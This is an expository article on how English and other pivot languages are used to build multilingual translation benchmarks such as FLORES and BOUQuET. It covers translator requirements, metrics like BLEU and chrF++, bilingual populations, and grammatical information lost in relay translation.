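# Pivot Languages and English-Centric Evaluation of Multilingual AI

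## How multilingual translation benchmarks are made

A pivot language is the language translators work from when they extend a set of test sentences to a new language. For most tests of multilingual AI, it is English. Researchers collect English sentences and hire people to translate them into Swahili, Thai or Quechua, then use the translations to measure how well an AI system handles those languages. English is a natural choice because so many people read it well as a second language. It works less well for many low-resource languages, which have little text, especially translated text, for training and testing systems. Their speakers often share Spanish, French, Russian or Indonesian with their neighbours instead of English. *BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a test set first written in languages other than English, points out that people who speak Guarani and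 Spanish are much easier to find than those who speak Guarani and English.

Whether the pivot affects a benchmark score depends on how the benchmark is built. The FLORES family, started in 2019 by researchers at Facebook (now Meta), covers more languages than any other test set with the same sentences in every language, and its papers describe in detail how it was made.

### One sentence on its way into FLORES

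The following sentence is an invented example from an English news report: *The river burst its banks on Monday night and flooded two villages, forcing about 300 people to sleep in a school.* It has 21 words, the average length of a FLORES sentence.

Goyal, Gao and colleagues explain in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* how they chose the benchmark's sentences. They picked articles at random from three English-language Wikimedia sites: Wikinews, the travel guide Wikivoyage, and Wikijunior, a collection of children's non-fiction. From each article they took three to five consecutive sentences, avoiding very short or malformed ones. This produced 3,001 sentences from 842 articles, about a third from each site.

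A translation company then received the whole set for each language. Its translators had to be native speakers of the language they were translating into and have a very high level of English, so a professional who works only between Spanish and Aymara could not have taken part. They also needed two to three years of experience with a relevant degree, or three to five years without one. The guidelines banned machine translation and asked for equivalent idioms instead of word-for-word translations. For example, a translator into Swahili should have described a river that "bursts its banks" with the phrase a Swahili newspaper would use. It is less clear how much of each article translators saw. Goyal and colleagues recorded each article's web address so that translators could look up the context, while Andrews and colleagues write that FLORES translators worked sentence by sentence with no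 context shown.

Next, other translators at the same company edited the draft, and software ran automatic checks. A second company then reviewed a fifth of the sentences, the same fifth in every language. Its reviewers marked errors in meaning, grammar, spelling, register and other categories as minor, major or critical, and converted them into a score out of 100. Any language that scored below 90 was sent back for re-translation, and 45 of the 101 were. Even in the languages that passed, an average of 15% of the reviewed sample had major or critical errors. Errors that nobody caught stayed in the reference translations used to score AI systems.

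Meta changed the process when it roughly doubled the number of languages. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) explains that translators and reviewers first agreed on script, spelling, loanwords and newly coined words, and that every translator for a language translated the same 200 sentences as a trial. Only ten languages then needed re-translation. The work still took 119 days for the average language and 287 days for difficult ones such as Sicilian and Buginese.

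### Directions

The finished benchmark contains the same sentences in every language, which makes it *multi-way parallel*. To test translation from Swahili to French, a developer gives the system the Swahili version (the *source*) and compares its French output with the human French version (the *reference translation*). Swahili to French and French to Swahili are separate *translation directions*.

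A benchmark with the same sentences in n languages can test n(n − 1) translation directions, because each language can be the source for the n − 1 others. FLORES-101 therefore covers 10,100 directions (Facebook AI, 2021), and the 204 language versions in FLORES-200 cover 41,412. Goyal and colleagues translated one set of English sentences into every other language because using separate text for thousands of language pairs would require translators who can read both languages in each pair, and most pairs have too few. They also noted that several low-resource Wikipedias have few articles with well-structured sentences. Their method made it possible to test regionally important pairs that researchers had mostly ignored, such as Xhosa and Zulu or Spanish and Aymara.

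The French and Swahili sentences were both translated from English, so in a Swahili-to-French test the source text and the reference are both translations. When English is the target, the reference is the original Wikimedia sentence. Goyal and colleagues conjectured that the peculiarities of translated text (*translationese*) would have a rather marginal effect on scores for low-resource languages, because systems at the time made so many severe mistakes. They did not measure the effect, and their argument gets weaker as systems improve.

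### Turning an output into a number

The most common automatic metric is BLEU, which dates from 2002. It measures how many of the output's single words and runs of two, three and four words also occur in the reference. In this invented example, the reference is *the river flooded two villages on Monday*, and two systems produce the outputs below.

| Output | Single words | Pairs | Threes | Fours | BLEU |
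|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the river flooded two towns on Monday | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 49 |
| on Monday the river put two villages under water | 6 of 9 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 |

The score is the geometric mean of the four fractions, times a penalty for outputs that are too short:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-word runs that match the reference. $BP$ is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it is $e^{1 - r/c}$ for a reference of $r$ words and an output of $c$ words. The first output mistranslates "villages" as "towns" and scores 49. The second is accurate but scores 0 because it shares no three-word run with the reference. In practice, developers pool the counts over the whole test set before taking the mean, so one sentence that would score 0 doesn't reduce the system's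 score to 0. A good translation still loses points for using different wording from the reference, whose own wording depends on who translated it and from what.

BLEU scores also depend on how text is split into words. Burmese and Khmer do not put spaces between words, and many languages have no standard word-splitting tool. Goyal and colleagues proposed spBLEU to avoid this problem. They trained a single splitter, with a vocabulary of 256,000 word pieces, on text in all the FLORES-101 languages. spBLEU is BLEU computed over those pieces.

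Another metric, chrF++, compares runs of characters, single words and word pairs. It measures how much of the output matches the reference and how much of the reference the output covers, and gives more weight to the second. If the output has *flooding* where the reference has *flooded*, chrF++ gives partial credit for the shared letters, while word-level BLEU gives none. This makes a large difference in languages that express much of their grammar through word endings.

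When Goyal and colleagues ranked translations by spBLEU and by BLEU, the rank correlation was 0.99 for French, Italian, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese, but only 0.41 for Tamil, which builds long words out of many parts. Across all the directions in FLORES-101, spBLEU and chrF++ had a correlation of 0.94. Chinese, Japanese and Korean followed trends of their own, so comparing raw scores between target languages is risky. These correlations don't measure how well the metrics match human readers' judgements. Nobody had collected such judgements for most FLORES languages, and Goyal and colleagues left the question for later.

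Learned metrics such as COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained on translations that people have already rated, and they predict the rating a new translation would get. The network usually receives the source, the output and the reference. It can give credit to the *under water* version above because it compares meaning to some degree and does not need the words to match. *Quality estimation*, which some versions of MetricX perform, is the same kind of prediction made from the source and the output alone. Dale, Burchell and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task*, describe a team that used MetricX-24 to check its own French translations, which humans had edited from machine drafts. The predicted error was lower for the edited versions than for any of the nine machine translations the team had started from.

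Quality estimation scores a translation without a reference, so nobody has to translate an answer key through a pivot language. But the learned metrics it uses are trained on human ratings. WMT (2026), the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, notes in a call for new datasets that these ratings exist for only a limited number of languages, and that nobody knows how well quality estimation works for the rest. Learned metrics tend to be least trustworthy in the languages where references are hardest to get.

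### From three languages to more than two hundred

The first FLORES differed considerably from its successors. In *The FLORES Evaluation Datasets for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Guzmán, Chen and colleagues (2019) covered two pairs, Nepali–English and Sinhala–English. They sampled 2,500 Wikipedia sentences in each of the three languages and had them translated in both directions, twice each by different translators. Their final test sets have 850 sentences first written in English and 850 first written in the other language. They chose this mix deliberately, and criticised an earlier Asian dataset for taking all its text from English, arguing that results on it might not carry over to text from low-resource languages.

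FLORES-101 gave up that balance to cover 10,100 translation directions. FLORES-200 kept the same English sentences and added more than a hundred languages, though not all of them were translated directly from English. *No Language Left Behind* lists eight exceptions. For the Mesopotamian, Ta'izzi-Adeni, Tunisian and Najdi varieties of Arabic, translators adapted the Modern Standard Arabic version, with the English beside it as context. For Acehnese, Banjar and Minangkabau in Arabic script, and for Tamasheq in Tifinagh script, they transliterated the existing Latin-script text. Meta's researchers said they tried sources other than English because many qualified translators do not speak English but can translate between other languages, and because some languages may be easier to translate from another source. Reviewers checked the adapted Arabic less thoroughly than usual, reading a tenth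 of the sentences and a list of equivalent terms, or only the list if a variety differed little from Modern Standard Arabic.

Since then a volunteer group, the Open Language Data Initiative, has taken over the public part of the data under the name FLORES+. Burchell, Maillard and colleagues (2024) write in *Findings of the WMT 2024 Shared Task* that its sentences were translated "almost universally from English". Contributors have added and corrected languages each year, and a few have worked from a regional language. The 2024 instructions encouraged people to translate from English, while those of 2025 and 2026 explicitly allow another starting language as long as contributors document it.

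Two other test sets often appear alongside FLORES. NTREX-128 contains news text, and its translators could see the full document. WMT24++, which Google Research manages, extends the English test data from WMT's 2024 competition and contains paragraph-length passages of literary text, news, social media and transcribed speech.

| Test set | Languages | Size | Text first written in |
|---|---|---|---|
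| FLORES (2019) | 3 | 1,700 test sentences per pair | English, Nepali, Sinhala |
| FLORES-101 | 101 | 3,001 sentences | English |
| FLORES-200 | 204 | 3,001 sentences | English |
| FLORES+ | about 220 | 2,009 sentences | English |
| NTREX-128 | 128 | 1,997 sentences | English |
| WMT24++ | 55 | 998 passages | English |

### "Pivot" and "English-centric"

Andrews and colleagues use "pivot language" to mean a well-resourced language from which human translators translate a dataset into a less well-resourced one, and this is the sense that matters for benchmarks. In machine translation research, the term more often refers to a step inside a system. If there is no training data for Swahili to Lao, a developer can run one system from Swahili to English and another from English to Lao. Dabre, Chu and Kunchukuttan (2020), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, note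 that errors from the first system compound in the second and that translation takes twice as long. Researchers who study the internal workings of language models also call English a pivot, meaning that a model trained mostly on English may process a question in Hindi through internal states that resemble its states for English. The pivot used to translate a test set, which could be Spanish, doesn't depend on how the systems tested on it work.

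The pivot can also differ from the *original language*, the one in which someone first wrote the sentence. For the Tunisian version of the flood sentence, the original language is English and the pivot is Modern Standard Arabic. This makes the Tunisian version a *relay translation*, a translation of a translation. Changing the pivot doesn't change the subject matter. A Quechua translator who works from Spanish still translates news and travel tips first written in English, with whatever the Spanish translator added or lost.

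"English-centric" can describe text first written in English, translations made from English, or evaluations that score only translation into and out of English. The 2019 FLORES benchmark is English-centric in its scoring, since every direction has English on one side, but half of its test sentences were first written in Nepali or Sinhala. All the text in FLORES-101 was first written in English, but developers can score any language pair. Goyal and colleagues tested a Facebook model on FLORES-101 and found an average spBLEU of 20.2 into English and 16.3 out of it, against about 8 over all directions. Reporting only the two English figures would make the model look more than twice as good as it was on the average pair. Part of that gap comes from training data, since most of the translated text available for these languages is paired with English.

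## Who is bilingual in which languages

For some languages, very few people could meet FLORES-101's two language requirements for translators, native command of the target language and a very high level of English. The argument for using other pivots starts from that shortage and has three steps:

1. The quality of a reference translation depends on how well the translator knows both languages.
2. For some languages, most people with that knowledge have learned a regional language such as Spanish or Indonesian, and few have learned English.
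3. For those languages, translating from the regional language gives better references, or gives references where there would otherwise be none.

Andrews and colleagues conclude that English is often a good pivot but not always the best one. They give no figures for their Guaraní example, and add that cultural proximity may make translation slightly easier. Their conclusion depends on better translators making up for the errors introduced when the regional version is itself a translation.

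### How fluent a translator has to be

Meta's researchers state their language requirements for translators on the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), a scale that runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for people who understand practically everything they read. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes MeDLEy, a set of training texts in 109 low-resource languages. The companies that translated it had to supply native-level speakers of the target language with C2 ability in the source language. For volunteers who add a language to BOUQuET, the guidelines from Andrews and colleagues only recommend C2 in the source language, and they advise against taking part with less than B2 (upper intermediate) in either language.

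How far a project can safely lower its English requirement depends on the text. Alastruey and colleagues graded the difficulty of passages in MeDLEy and in NLLB-Seed, an earlier Meta training set of English Wikipedia sentences. They put 54% of NLLB-Seed at C1 or C2, against 10% of MeDLEy. A B2 reader could therefore cope with most of MeDLEy but less than half of NLLB-Seed. Developers who choose encyclopaedic English for a benchmark exclude people who don't know English and many who know it fairly well.

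Fluent speakers may still disagree about how to write their language. Alastruey and colleagues print a MeDLEy passage in Wolof, the most widely spoken language of Senegal. Its translator worked from English but often wrote the *u* sound as *ou*, a French habit that the official Wolof spelling doesn't follow. After the researchers trained an existing translation model further on MeDLEy's Wolof texts, its chrF++ score on BOUQuET fell from 33.6 to 23.8 for translation into Wolof but rose from 41.3 to 43.9 for translation from Wolof into English. They don't explain the drop. The model may have become better at translating from Wolof while learning spellings that differ from those in the references, though one printed passage is weak evidence for that.

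### Older speakers and younger speakers

English can be a poor pivot even in a community where many people speak the local language and many others speak English. Alastruey and colleagues trace this to migration. When a country's economy shifts from farming towards industry and services, young people leave the countryside for cities and universities. The older generation is fluent in the local language and usually also in the country's official language. The younger generation speaks the official language natively or nearly so and learns a lingua franca for business and research, most often English, but knows the local language less well. The researchers say the vast majority of underserved languages show this break between generations. For example, they would pair Spanish with Mískito, from the Caribbean coast of Nicaragua and Honduras, and with K'iche', a Mayan language of Guatemala.

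An invented community of 100,000 people shows the effect on the supply of translators.

| | Older, rural | Younger, urban |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Fluent in the local language | 90% | 25% |
| Fluent in Spanish | 70% | 95% |
| Fluent in English | 2% | 15% |

If, within each generation, knowing one of these languages makes a person neither more nor less likely to know another, the number of people fluent in both the local language and Spanish is 60,000 × 0.9 × 0.7 plus 40,000 × 0.25 × 0.95, or 47,300. The same calculation for the local language and English gives 2,580. A planner who knew only that 64% of the whole community know the local language and 7.2% know English might multiply the two and expect 4,608 people to know both, which is nearly 80% too many. The same method overstates the number who know Spanish and the local language by only 8%. Censuses often report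 each language separately, so planners who rely on them will tend to overestimate how many people can translate from English.

The mechanism is plausible, but Alastruey and colleagues give no counts to support it for Mískito, K'iche' or any other language. Mískito is the less obvious of their two cases because some of its speakers' neighbours on the coast speak an English-based creole. The mechanism also depends on which language is official. In Ghana and Nigeria, where English is official, the older people who stay in the villages are more likely to have English as their second language than Spanish or French. The mechanism also doesn't explain the Guaraní example, since most Paraguayans still speak Guaraní at home.

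### Paraguay and Ghana

Guaraní's position is unusual for an Indigenous language of the Americas. In an article on Paraguay's languages, Miguel Ángel Verón writes that the country remained largely monolingual in Guaraní for a century after independence in 1811. The 1992 constitution made Guaraní official alongside Spanish.

In 2024, Paraguay's statistics institute asked people aged five and over which languages they spoke at home. According to The Asunción Times' *Languages Spoken In Paraguay*, 38.7% spoke both Guaraní and Spanish, 30% mainly Guaraní, 28.5% Spanish and 2.4% another language. The survey left out some departments, including Boquerón. In a country of about six million people, 38.7% is roughly two million. The true number of bilinguals is probably higher, since many people who mainly speak Guaraní at home will have learned Spanish at school.

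The published results have no separate figure for English, which is included in the 2.4% along with Portuguese, German and Paraguay's other Indigenous languages. The results also don't show how many people know English but don't speak it at home. About 69% of Paraguayans speak Guaraní at home at least part of the time. For Guaraní–English bilinguals to be as numerous as the 38.7% who use Guaraní and Spanish, 56% of those Guaraní speakers would have to know English, which is far higher than is plausible in a country where English has no official role.

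Meta found people to translate from English into Guaraní, which is in FLORES-200 and isn't among that benchmark's eight exceptions to translation directly from English. A benchmark needs only a handful of translators per language, so a shortage of bilinguals is likely to cause higher prices, longer waits and weaker candidates long before it keeps a language out of the benchmark.

GNA's *2021 PHC* (2022), a Ghana News Agency report on the 2021 census, puts the share of Ghanaians aged six and over who can read and write at 69.8%. The census also recorded which languages people could read and write, skills a translator needs more than the ability to speak a language at home. Among people literate in two languages, 95.6% were literate in English and one Ghanaian language, according to the broadcaster Peace FM Online. All other pairs, including French with a Ghanaian language, made up the remaining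 4.4%, although French is the obvious rival to English as the language of school and government in neighbouring Togo and Côte d'Ivoire.

Ghana Districts, a site with profiles of local areas, breaks down literacy by language for people aged 11 and over in Accra. The figures appear to be shares of those who can read. They show that 52% read English and a Ghanaian language, 40% only English, 5% only a Ghanaian language, 2% English, French and a Ghanaian language, and 1% English and French. Everyone listed as reading both French and a Ghanaian language also reads English, so a benchmark team in Accra would gain no translators by switching its source language from English to French.

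| Place | People counted | Local language and English | Local language and the rival pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraguay, 2024 | Aged 5 and over, by languages spoken at home | No figure | 38.7% (Spanish) |
| Accra | Literate and aged 11 and over, by languages read | 54% | 2% (French) |

The rows measure different things, so figures can be compared only within a row. The Ghanaian figures also combine all the country's languages. Twi has millions of speakers, while languages of the north may have very few people who can write them. Only 32.8% of people in Savannah Region can read and write, compared with 87.9% in Greater Accra. In Accra, 40% read only English, so the scarce skill may be writing the local language, and choosing a different pivot would not solve that.

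### What Meta found with 275 languages

Linguists first wrote BOUQuET in eight languages other than English, and its makers have since tried several pivot languages at scale. Andrews and colleagues reported 55 finished languages in 2025. Alastruey and colleagues count 275, with a language counted once for each script it uses. Volunteers translated 18 of the 275, 16 of them through Mozilla's Common Voice, and Meta paid translation companies for the rest. For 101 of the 275, fewer than 40,000 translated documents, mostly single sentences, exist for training. The expansion therefore included many languages for which translators are hard to find.

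Alastruey and colleagues write that French, Indonesian, Swahili and Spanish "appear to ease resourcing and translation more than others", and that German and Hindi are less helpful. They put Arabic, Mandarin and Russian in neither group. Swahili wasn't among the original pivots, so Meta must have added it later. The researchers also complain that companies relying exclusively on English delivered worse translations, drove up costs and failed to deliver a significant amount of the work.

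This is the most direct evidence for the bilingual-supply argument, but it consists of only two sentences and a chart showing which pivots translators used for each language. Alastruey and colleagues give no quality scores, prices or counts of undelivered work. The companies that worked only from English probably differed from the others in more than their choice of pivot. A company with staff in Guatemala City can recruit K'iche' speakers in person and have them work from Spanish. One that recruits online from London may offer only English because it has no local contacts. Its translations may be worse because of who it hires, poor supervision or low pay, and giving it the Spanish text might not help. The companies may also have been assigned different languages, some harder to staff than others.

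The complaints about cost and missing work are better founded than the one about quality, because any client can see a high invoice or a missing file, but judging a translation requires someone who reads the language. Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of MeDLEy that they rely mainly on outside companies for both translation and checking in low-resource languages, and that their in-house experts can check only better-resourced ones.

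A fairer test would be hard to run because researchers can't randomly assign translators to work from English or Spanish when most of them read only one of the two well enough. They could instead randomise hiring. A company would get the same budget and deadline for every language, and would advertise for English readers in a random half of the languages and for readers of the regional language in the other half. Bilingual judges who did not know the pivot would then rate the results. Nobody appears to have done this.

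A client can let translators choose their pivot language, so it doesn't have to pick one before hiring them. MeDLEy's translators picked whichever of eight pivots they preferred. In the examples that Alastruey and colleagues print, the translator into Hehe, a language of Tanzania, worked from Swahili, and the translator into Angkola Batak, a language of Sumatra, worked from Indonesian. The Wolof translator chose English over French, which would be odd in Senegal but less so in the Gambia, where people also speak Wolof and English is the official language. A rule that assigned one pivot to each region could have given this translator the wrong one.

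### Why Hindi helped less than its size suggests

Alastruey and colleagues don't explain why Hindi, which has several times as many speakers as Swahili, is grouped with German. German's placement is easy to explain because few speakers of low-resource languages learn it as a second language. There are several possible reasons for Hindi's.

A pivot language's total number of speakers does not show how many people can translate from it into other languages. Most people who speak Hindi grew up with it, and they can't translate into Bodo, for example, unless they are also fluent in Bodo. Most speakers of Indonesian and Swahili learned them as second languages, and their mother tongue is often one that a benchmark lacks.

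Hindi also has to compete with English. Educated Indians who could reach C2 in a second language have often studied in English, and translation companies can sell English–Tamil work to many more clients than Hindi–Tamil work. French in Mali and Spanish in Guatemala face much less competition from English. If this is the main reason few companies have used Hindi as a pivot, it might still work well as one.

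Script is another limit. Spoken Hindi and Urdu are close enough that many Pakistanis could follow BOUQuET's Hindi sentences if someone read them aloud, but few can read Devanagari, the script used for the Hindi version. Urdu would suit them better, but Andrews and colleagues don't offer it to volunteers as a source language.

Finally, the result depends on which languages Meta commissioned. A project that ordered dozens of languages from Indonesia and West Africa and only a few from northern India would find Indonesian and French more useful than Hindi, no matter how many potential translators Hindi had. Nobody has tested these explanations against one another. A count, for each language, of the pivots that companies offered and translators refused would distinguish between most of them.

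### Judges need two languages as well

Bilingual judges are scarce, just as bilingual translators are. A judge who knows both the source and target languages can compare a system's output directly with the original, while one who knows only the target language needs a reference translation. Judges who know only the target language are much easier to find, but any errors in the reference affect their judgments, including errors by a translator who struggled with the pivot language.

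In *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages*, Ahsan, Mujadia and colleagues (2025) used bilingual judges to rate translations from English and Hindi into 13 Indian languages, as training data for a learned metric. They collected over a million individual ratings, then averaged and filtered them to get 221,941 rated items. They assumed that judges knew their native language, but gave everyone who signed up a reading test in English or Hindi to check that they knew the source language. The English passages came mostly from college English exams in China, with one on medicine, and the Hindi passages came from school-leaving exam material and news stories.

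The pass mark was six out of ten. If each question had four options, a person who knew four answers and guessed the rest would pass nearly half the time, so some judges may have understood the source language poorly. The tests also differed in content, so the pass rates don't show whether Indian judges generally read English or Hindi better.

Ahsan and colleagues collected ratings of translations from both English and Hindi for nine languages, including Tamil, Telugu and Kannada from the south of India. They therefore found people who could judge from Hindi even in regions where English is a strong competitor, which weakens the idea that Hindi didn't work for Meta because there were too few bilinguals. For the three languages they describe as having almost no digital presence, they collected ratings from only one source language, English for Kashmiri and Hindi for Dogri and Sindhi. They don't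 say why, but they may have lacked judges or simply text, since they took their sentences from existing translated collections. Either way, a metric whose only Dogri training data is these ratings has no human judgements of English-to-Dogri translations to learn from.

Meta has shown that judges can be found for language pairs without English. Its Met-BOUQuET collection, which Alastruey and colleagues describe in the same paper, has human ratings for 161 translation directions, 118 of which don't involve English. In the ratings collected for the *No Language Left Behind* project, 20 of the 52 directions didn't involve English.

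Some translators have also rated how difficult their source text was to translate. Mozilla Data Collective's *Sentence translation difficulty in English* (2026) covers 1,990 English sentences from BOUQuET. Speakers of six Indigenous languages of Pakistan, including Balti, Kalasha and Saraiki, scored each sentence from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult) as they translated it. They considered grammar, concepts and terminology. A companion set, Mozilla Data Collective's *Sentence translation difficulty in Spanish* (2026), has ratings of the Spanish version from speakers of Highland Puebla Nahuatl and Cuicatec, from Mexico, and Kaqchikel, from Guatemala.

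The average ratings can't show which pivot translators found easier, because the Spanish scale has three points instead of five, the target languages are different, and each language's scores come from only one or a few people. The raters of the Spanish set are described as bilingual in Spanish, but the description of the English set doesn't include how well its raters know English. A translator who misreads a sentence without noticing may also mark it as easy.

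The ratings show who can take part. The Nahuatl translator has a secondary school education, reads Spanish, and probably would not have qualified under the rules for FLORES-101.

Since both sets contain the same sentences, researchers could look for ones that rank among the hardest in English and among the easiest in Spanish. Differences between the target languages would explain some of these, but a consistent pattern would suggest that the English wording made them difficult. Researchers could test this more directly by asking people who read both Urdu and English to rate the same sentences in each language, but this would first require an Urdu version of BOUQuET.

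## What English grammar leaves out

A translator with perfect English can still write a wrong reference translation, because English sentences often lack information that the target language requires. English uses *you* for one person or several, and for a close friend or a judge. *I am tired* doesn't show whether the speaker is a man or a woman, while a Spanish speaker has to choose between *cansado* and *cansada*. When someone writes a test sentence in Spanish and a French translator works from its English version, the translator may have to guess details that were clear in the Spanish.

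### Six ways to ask one question

In this invented example, a hotel clerk asks a guest *¿Está usted segura de que quiere volver sola al pueblo?* *Usted* is a polite "you" for one person, and the endings of *segura* (sure) and *sola* (alone) show that the guest is a woman. The English version, *Are you sure you want to go back to the village alone?*, could be addressed to anyone. French has different forms for most combinations of formality, number and gender, so a translator working from the English has to choose one of six sentences.

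| Who "you" is | French sentence | BLEU against the first row |
|---|---|---|
| One man, familiar | Tu es sûr de vouloir rentrer au village seul ? | 100 |
| One woman, familiar | Tu es sûre de vouloir rentrer au village seule ? | 51 |
| One man, polite | Vous êtes sûr de vouloir rentrer au village seul ? | 73 |
| One woman, polite | Vous êtes sûre de vouloir rentrer au village seule ? | 45 |
| Several people, at least one a man | Vous êtes sûrs de vouloir rentrer au village seuls ? | 45 |
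| Several women | Vous êtes sûres de vouloir rentrer au village seules ? | 45 |

Only the fourth row matches the Spanish. Suppose the translator saw only the English, imagined two male friends talking, and wrote the first row as the reference. In a Spanish-to-French test, a system that translates the question correctly would then score 45, because it shares 5 of 9 words, 4 of 8 word pairs, 3 of 7 three-word sequences and 2 of 6 four-word sequences with the reference. A system that ignores *usted* and the feminine endings would score 100.

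In an English-to-French test, all six sentences are acceptable because the system has no more information than the translator had, but five lose points for differing from the reference. chrF++ would deduct fewer points, because *sûr* and *sûre* share most of their letters. Quality estimation doesn't use the faulty reference, but it helps only if the metric detects a difference as small as the last letter of *seule*.

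The total penalty over a test set depends on what systems tend to guess. *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023) describes a set of English sentences that leave gender open, with separate masculine and feminine human translations. On average, a system translating from English scored more than 8 spBLEU points lower against the feminine references than against the masculine ones. Scores were lower with feminine references in twenty languages and slightly higher only in Czech and Thai. Both references are correct translations of the English, so the gap reflects the system's strong tendency to produce masculine forms. Accepting either version as a match raised the average only 0.7 points above the score with masculine references alone.

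A model's score can also change with its instructions. In *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023), LLaMA's ordinary translations into Catalan scored 0.84 against masculine references and 0.78 against feminine ones on a learned metric. When LLaMA was prompted for feminine forms, it scored 0.77 against the masculine references and 0.82 against the feminine ones. The German scores hardly changed, perhaps because German adjectives don't change with gender after a verb like "to be".

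Some learned metrics are barely sensitive to gender. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), a paper on a speech translation system, reports that scores on BLASER 2.0, which has a scale of roughly 1 to 5, drop by an average of 0.02 points with feminine references. A metric that barely penalises a different guess about gender will also barely reward a correct translation of *sola*.

The sentences in these experiments always raise the problem, but ordinary text raises it less often. Alastruey and colleagues used a parser to label grammatical person in the English side of several training sets. In NLLB-Seed, the set of Wikipedia sentences, 97% of the labels were third person and almost none were second person. In MeDLEy, 32% were first person and 14% second. FLORES is probably closer to NLLB-Seed, although a third of it comes from a travel guide, and travel guides often address the reader as "you". Third-person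 sentences can also raise the problem. To translate a news item about "the minister" into Spanish, a translator has to choose between *ministro* and *ministra*. Alastruey and colleagues criticize FLORES and the test sets derived from it for lacking information about people known only by a name or title.

### Paragraphs and notes

In a text message exchange in BOUQuET, Guillermo asks *Habéis cenado ya?* The English version is *Have you had dinner already?* The Spanish verb shows that he is writing to more than one person and is on familiar terms with them. The English question alone shows neither, but Jaime replies that "we" were thinking about going out, so a French translator who sees both messages knows to use the plural.

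A Hindi translator also needs to know how close the friends are, because Hindi has three levels of politeness for "you". BOUQuET gives this information in register labels of up to three letters. Andrews and colleagues label Guillermo's message *mrk*: *m* for a text whose readers can reply, *r* for one written on the spot, and *k* for people who know each other as equals. The linguists also recorded the level of formality and the relationship between the people involved, and could add comments on a sentence or a whole paragraph. The comments give the gender of the speaker or addressee where it isn't obvious, and note features such as slang or archaic verb forms.

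FLORES translators, by contrast, worked on isolated sentences, according to Andrews and colleagues. Review could not make up for the missing context. Reviewers following the guidelines from Goyal and colleagues checked for wrong number and wrong register, but all six French questions are consistent with the English, so a reviewer comparing the two would have passed any of them. Register was among the categories with few errors, as one would expect whether or not the translators guessed correctly.

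OLDI's *Translation guidelines*, which now govern additions to FLORES+, call for consulting the source document "if available" and using a formal tone for encyclopaedic text. They don't cover the gender or number of "you". Flitto's *Short Text Style and Formality General Guidlines*, written for the translation company's own projects, make informal language the default. A French translator would probably have addressed the hotel guest as *vous* under OLDI's guidelines and *tu* under Flitto's.

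BOUQuET's remedy still has weaknesses. Translators may not read the context. For NTREX-128, it was unknown whether, or how much, the translators had used the full documents. There also seems to be no published comparison of translations made with and without notes.

BOUQuET also used English as an intermediate language. Its linguists translated their sentences into English, and colleagues produced the other pivot versions from that text. Guillermo's familiar plural therefore appeared in the Hindi version only if the Hindi linguist used the context. Andrews and colleagues checked for this by looking at pronouns, vocabulary and verb tenses across each paragraph. In one paragraph, they found three different Russian terms for the same Indonesian potato fritters and corrected them.

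The third weakness is that notes tell the human translator who is speaking, but a system tested on the English sentence alone still has to guess. Better references could therefore lower the scores of systems translating from English, while systems translating from the Spanish original would be scored fairly. Testing on whole paragraphs narrows the difference, because the system can then read Jaime's reply.

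### How MeDLEy was built

The paper on the MeDLEy training set examines what happens to grammar when text is translated through English. It starts from 61 grammatical features in 18 categories, such as the future tense, polite forms and a "we" that excludes the listener. It selects each feature for its function, such as showing location, because languages express the same function in different ways. English uses a preposition, as in *in my house*, while Marathi adds an ending to the word for "house".

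Software randomly combined the features into templates, with five features each at first and four later. Each template also specified a type of text, a length of two to five sentences and one of five languages: English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish or German. Linguists then wrote a paragraph from each template that contained all its features and sounded natural. They could drop a feature that didn't fit, and dropped 21 of more than 2,500. They wrote 605 paragraphs, with about 2,200 sentences in total.

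The linguists translated their paragraphs into English and added notes on anything the text didn't show. In one paragraph, a man asks a chatbot what to take to dinner with the parents of his *pareja*, a Spanish word for a partner of either sex. According to the note, the partner should be male if a language requires a gender. Software then translated the English into the other pivot languages, and professional translators corrected the output.

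Those translators also adapted the notes to each pivot. Indonesian has two words for "we", *kita* if it includes the listener and *kami* if it doesn't, so they deleted the English version's notes on whether "we" included the listener. Indonesian uses *dia* for both "he" and "she", so they added notes such as "Sam is female". Translators into the 109 low-resource languages thus received notes on what their chosen pivot left unspecified.

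### What survives one translation, and two

To find out whether the features survived, Alastruey and colleagues looked for ten features in English translations of 120 paragraphs first written in Russian or Spanish. They then looked for the same features after the English versions were translated into the other language, Spanish for the Russian paragraphs and Russian for the Spanish ones. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each feature was present.

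| Feature | Russian to English | Then to Spanish | Spanish to English | Then to Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dative (marks a recipient) | 47 | 60 | 56 | 22 |
| Instrumental (marks a tool or companion) | 50 | 50 | 92 | 69 |
| Past tense | 97 | 90 | 94 | 91 |
| Passive | 89 | 100 | 82 | 73 |
| Imperative | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Verb with a giver, a gift and a recipient | 92 | 92 | 69 | 69 |
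| Unusual word order, for emphasis | 18 | 24 | 0 | 33 |
| Compound word | 89 | 67 | 86 | 89 |
| Intensifier, such as "very" | 56 | 56 | 88 | 88 |
| Evidence for a statement, such as "reportedly" | 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 |

Of the 40 rates, 32 are above 50%. Commands survived every time, and the past tense nearly always did. The Spanish dative had the lowest rate after two steps, partly because Spanish uses it in ways that have no English equivalent. For example, *te los tienes que fumar*, literally "you have to smoke them for yourself", becomes *you have to put up with them* in the English translation.

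When Spanish paragraphs with unusual word order were translated into English, that order always disappeared, but it reappeared in a third of the Russian translations. An example translated from Russian to English and then to Spanish shows how this can happen. Sunlight has just lit up a room when a car drives down the street. The Russian puts the verb before the car, the English puts the car first, and the Spanish puts the verb first again (*pasó un coche*). Spanish and Russian both tend to place something newly mentioned after the verb, so the Spanish translator could restore the order without seeing the Russian.

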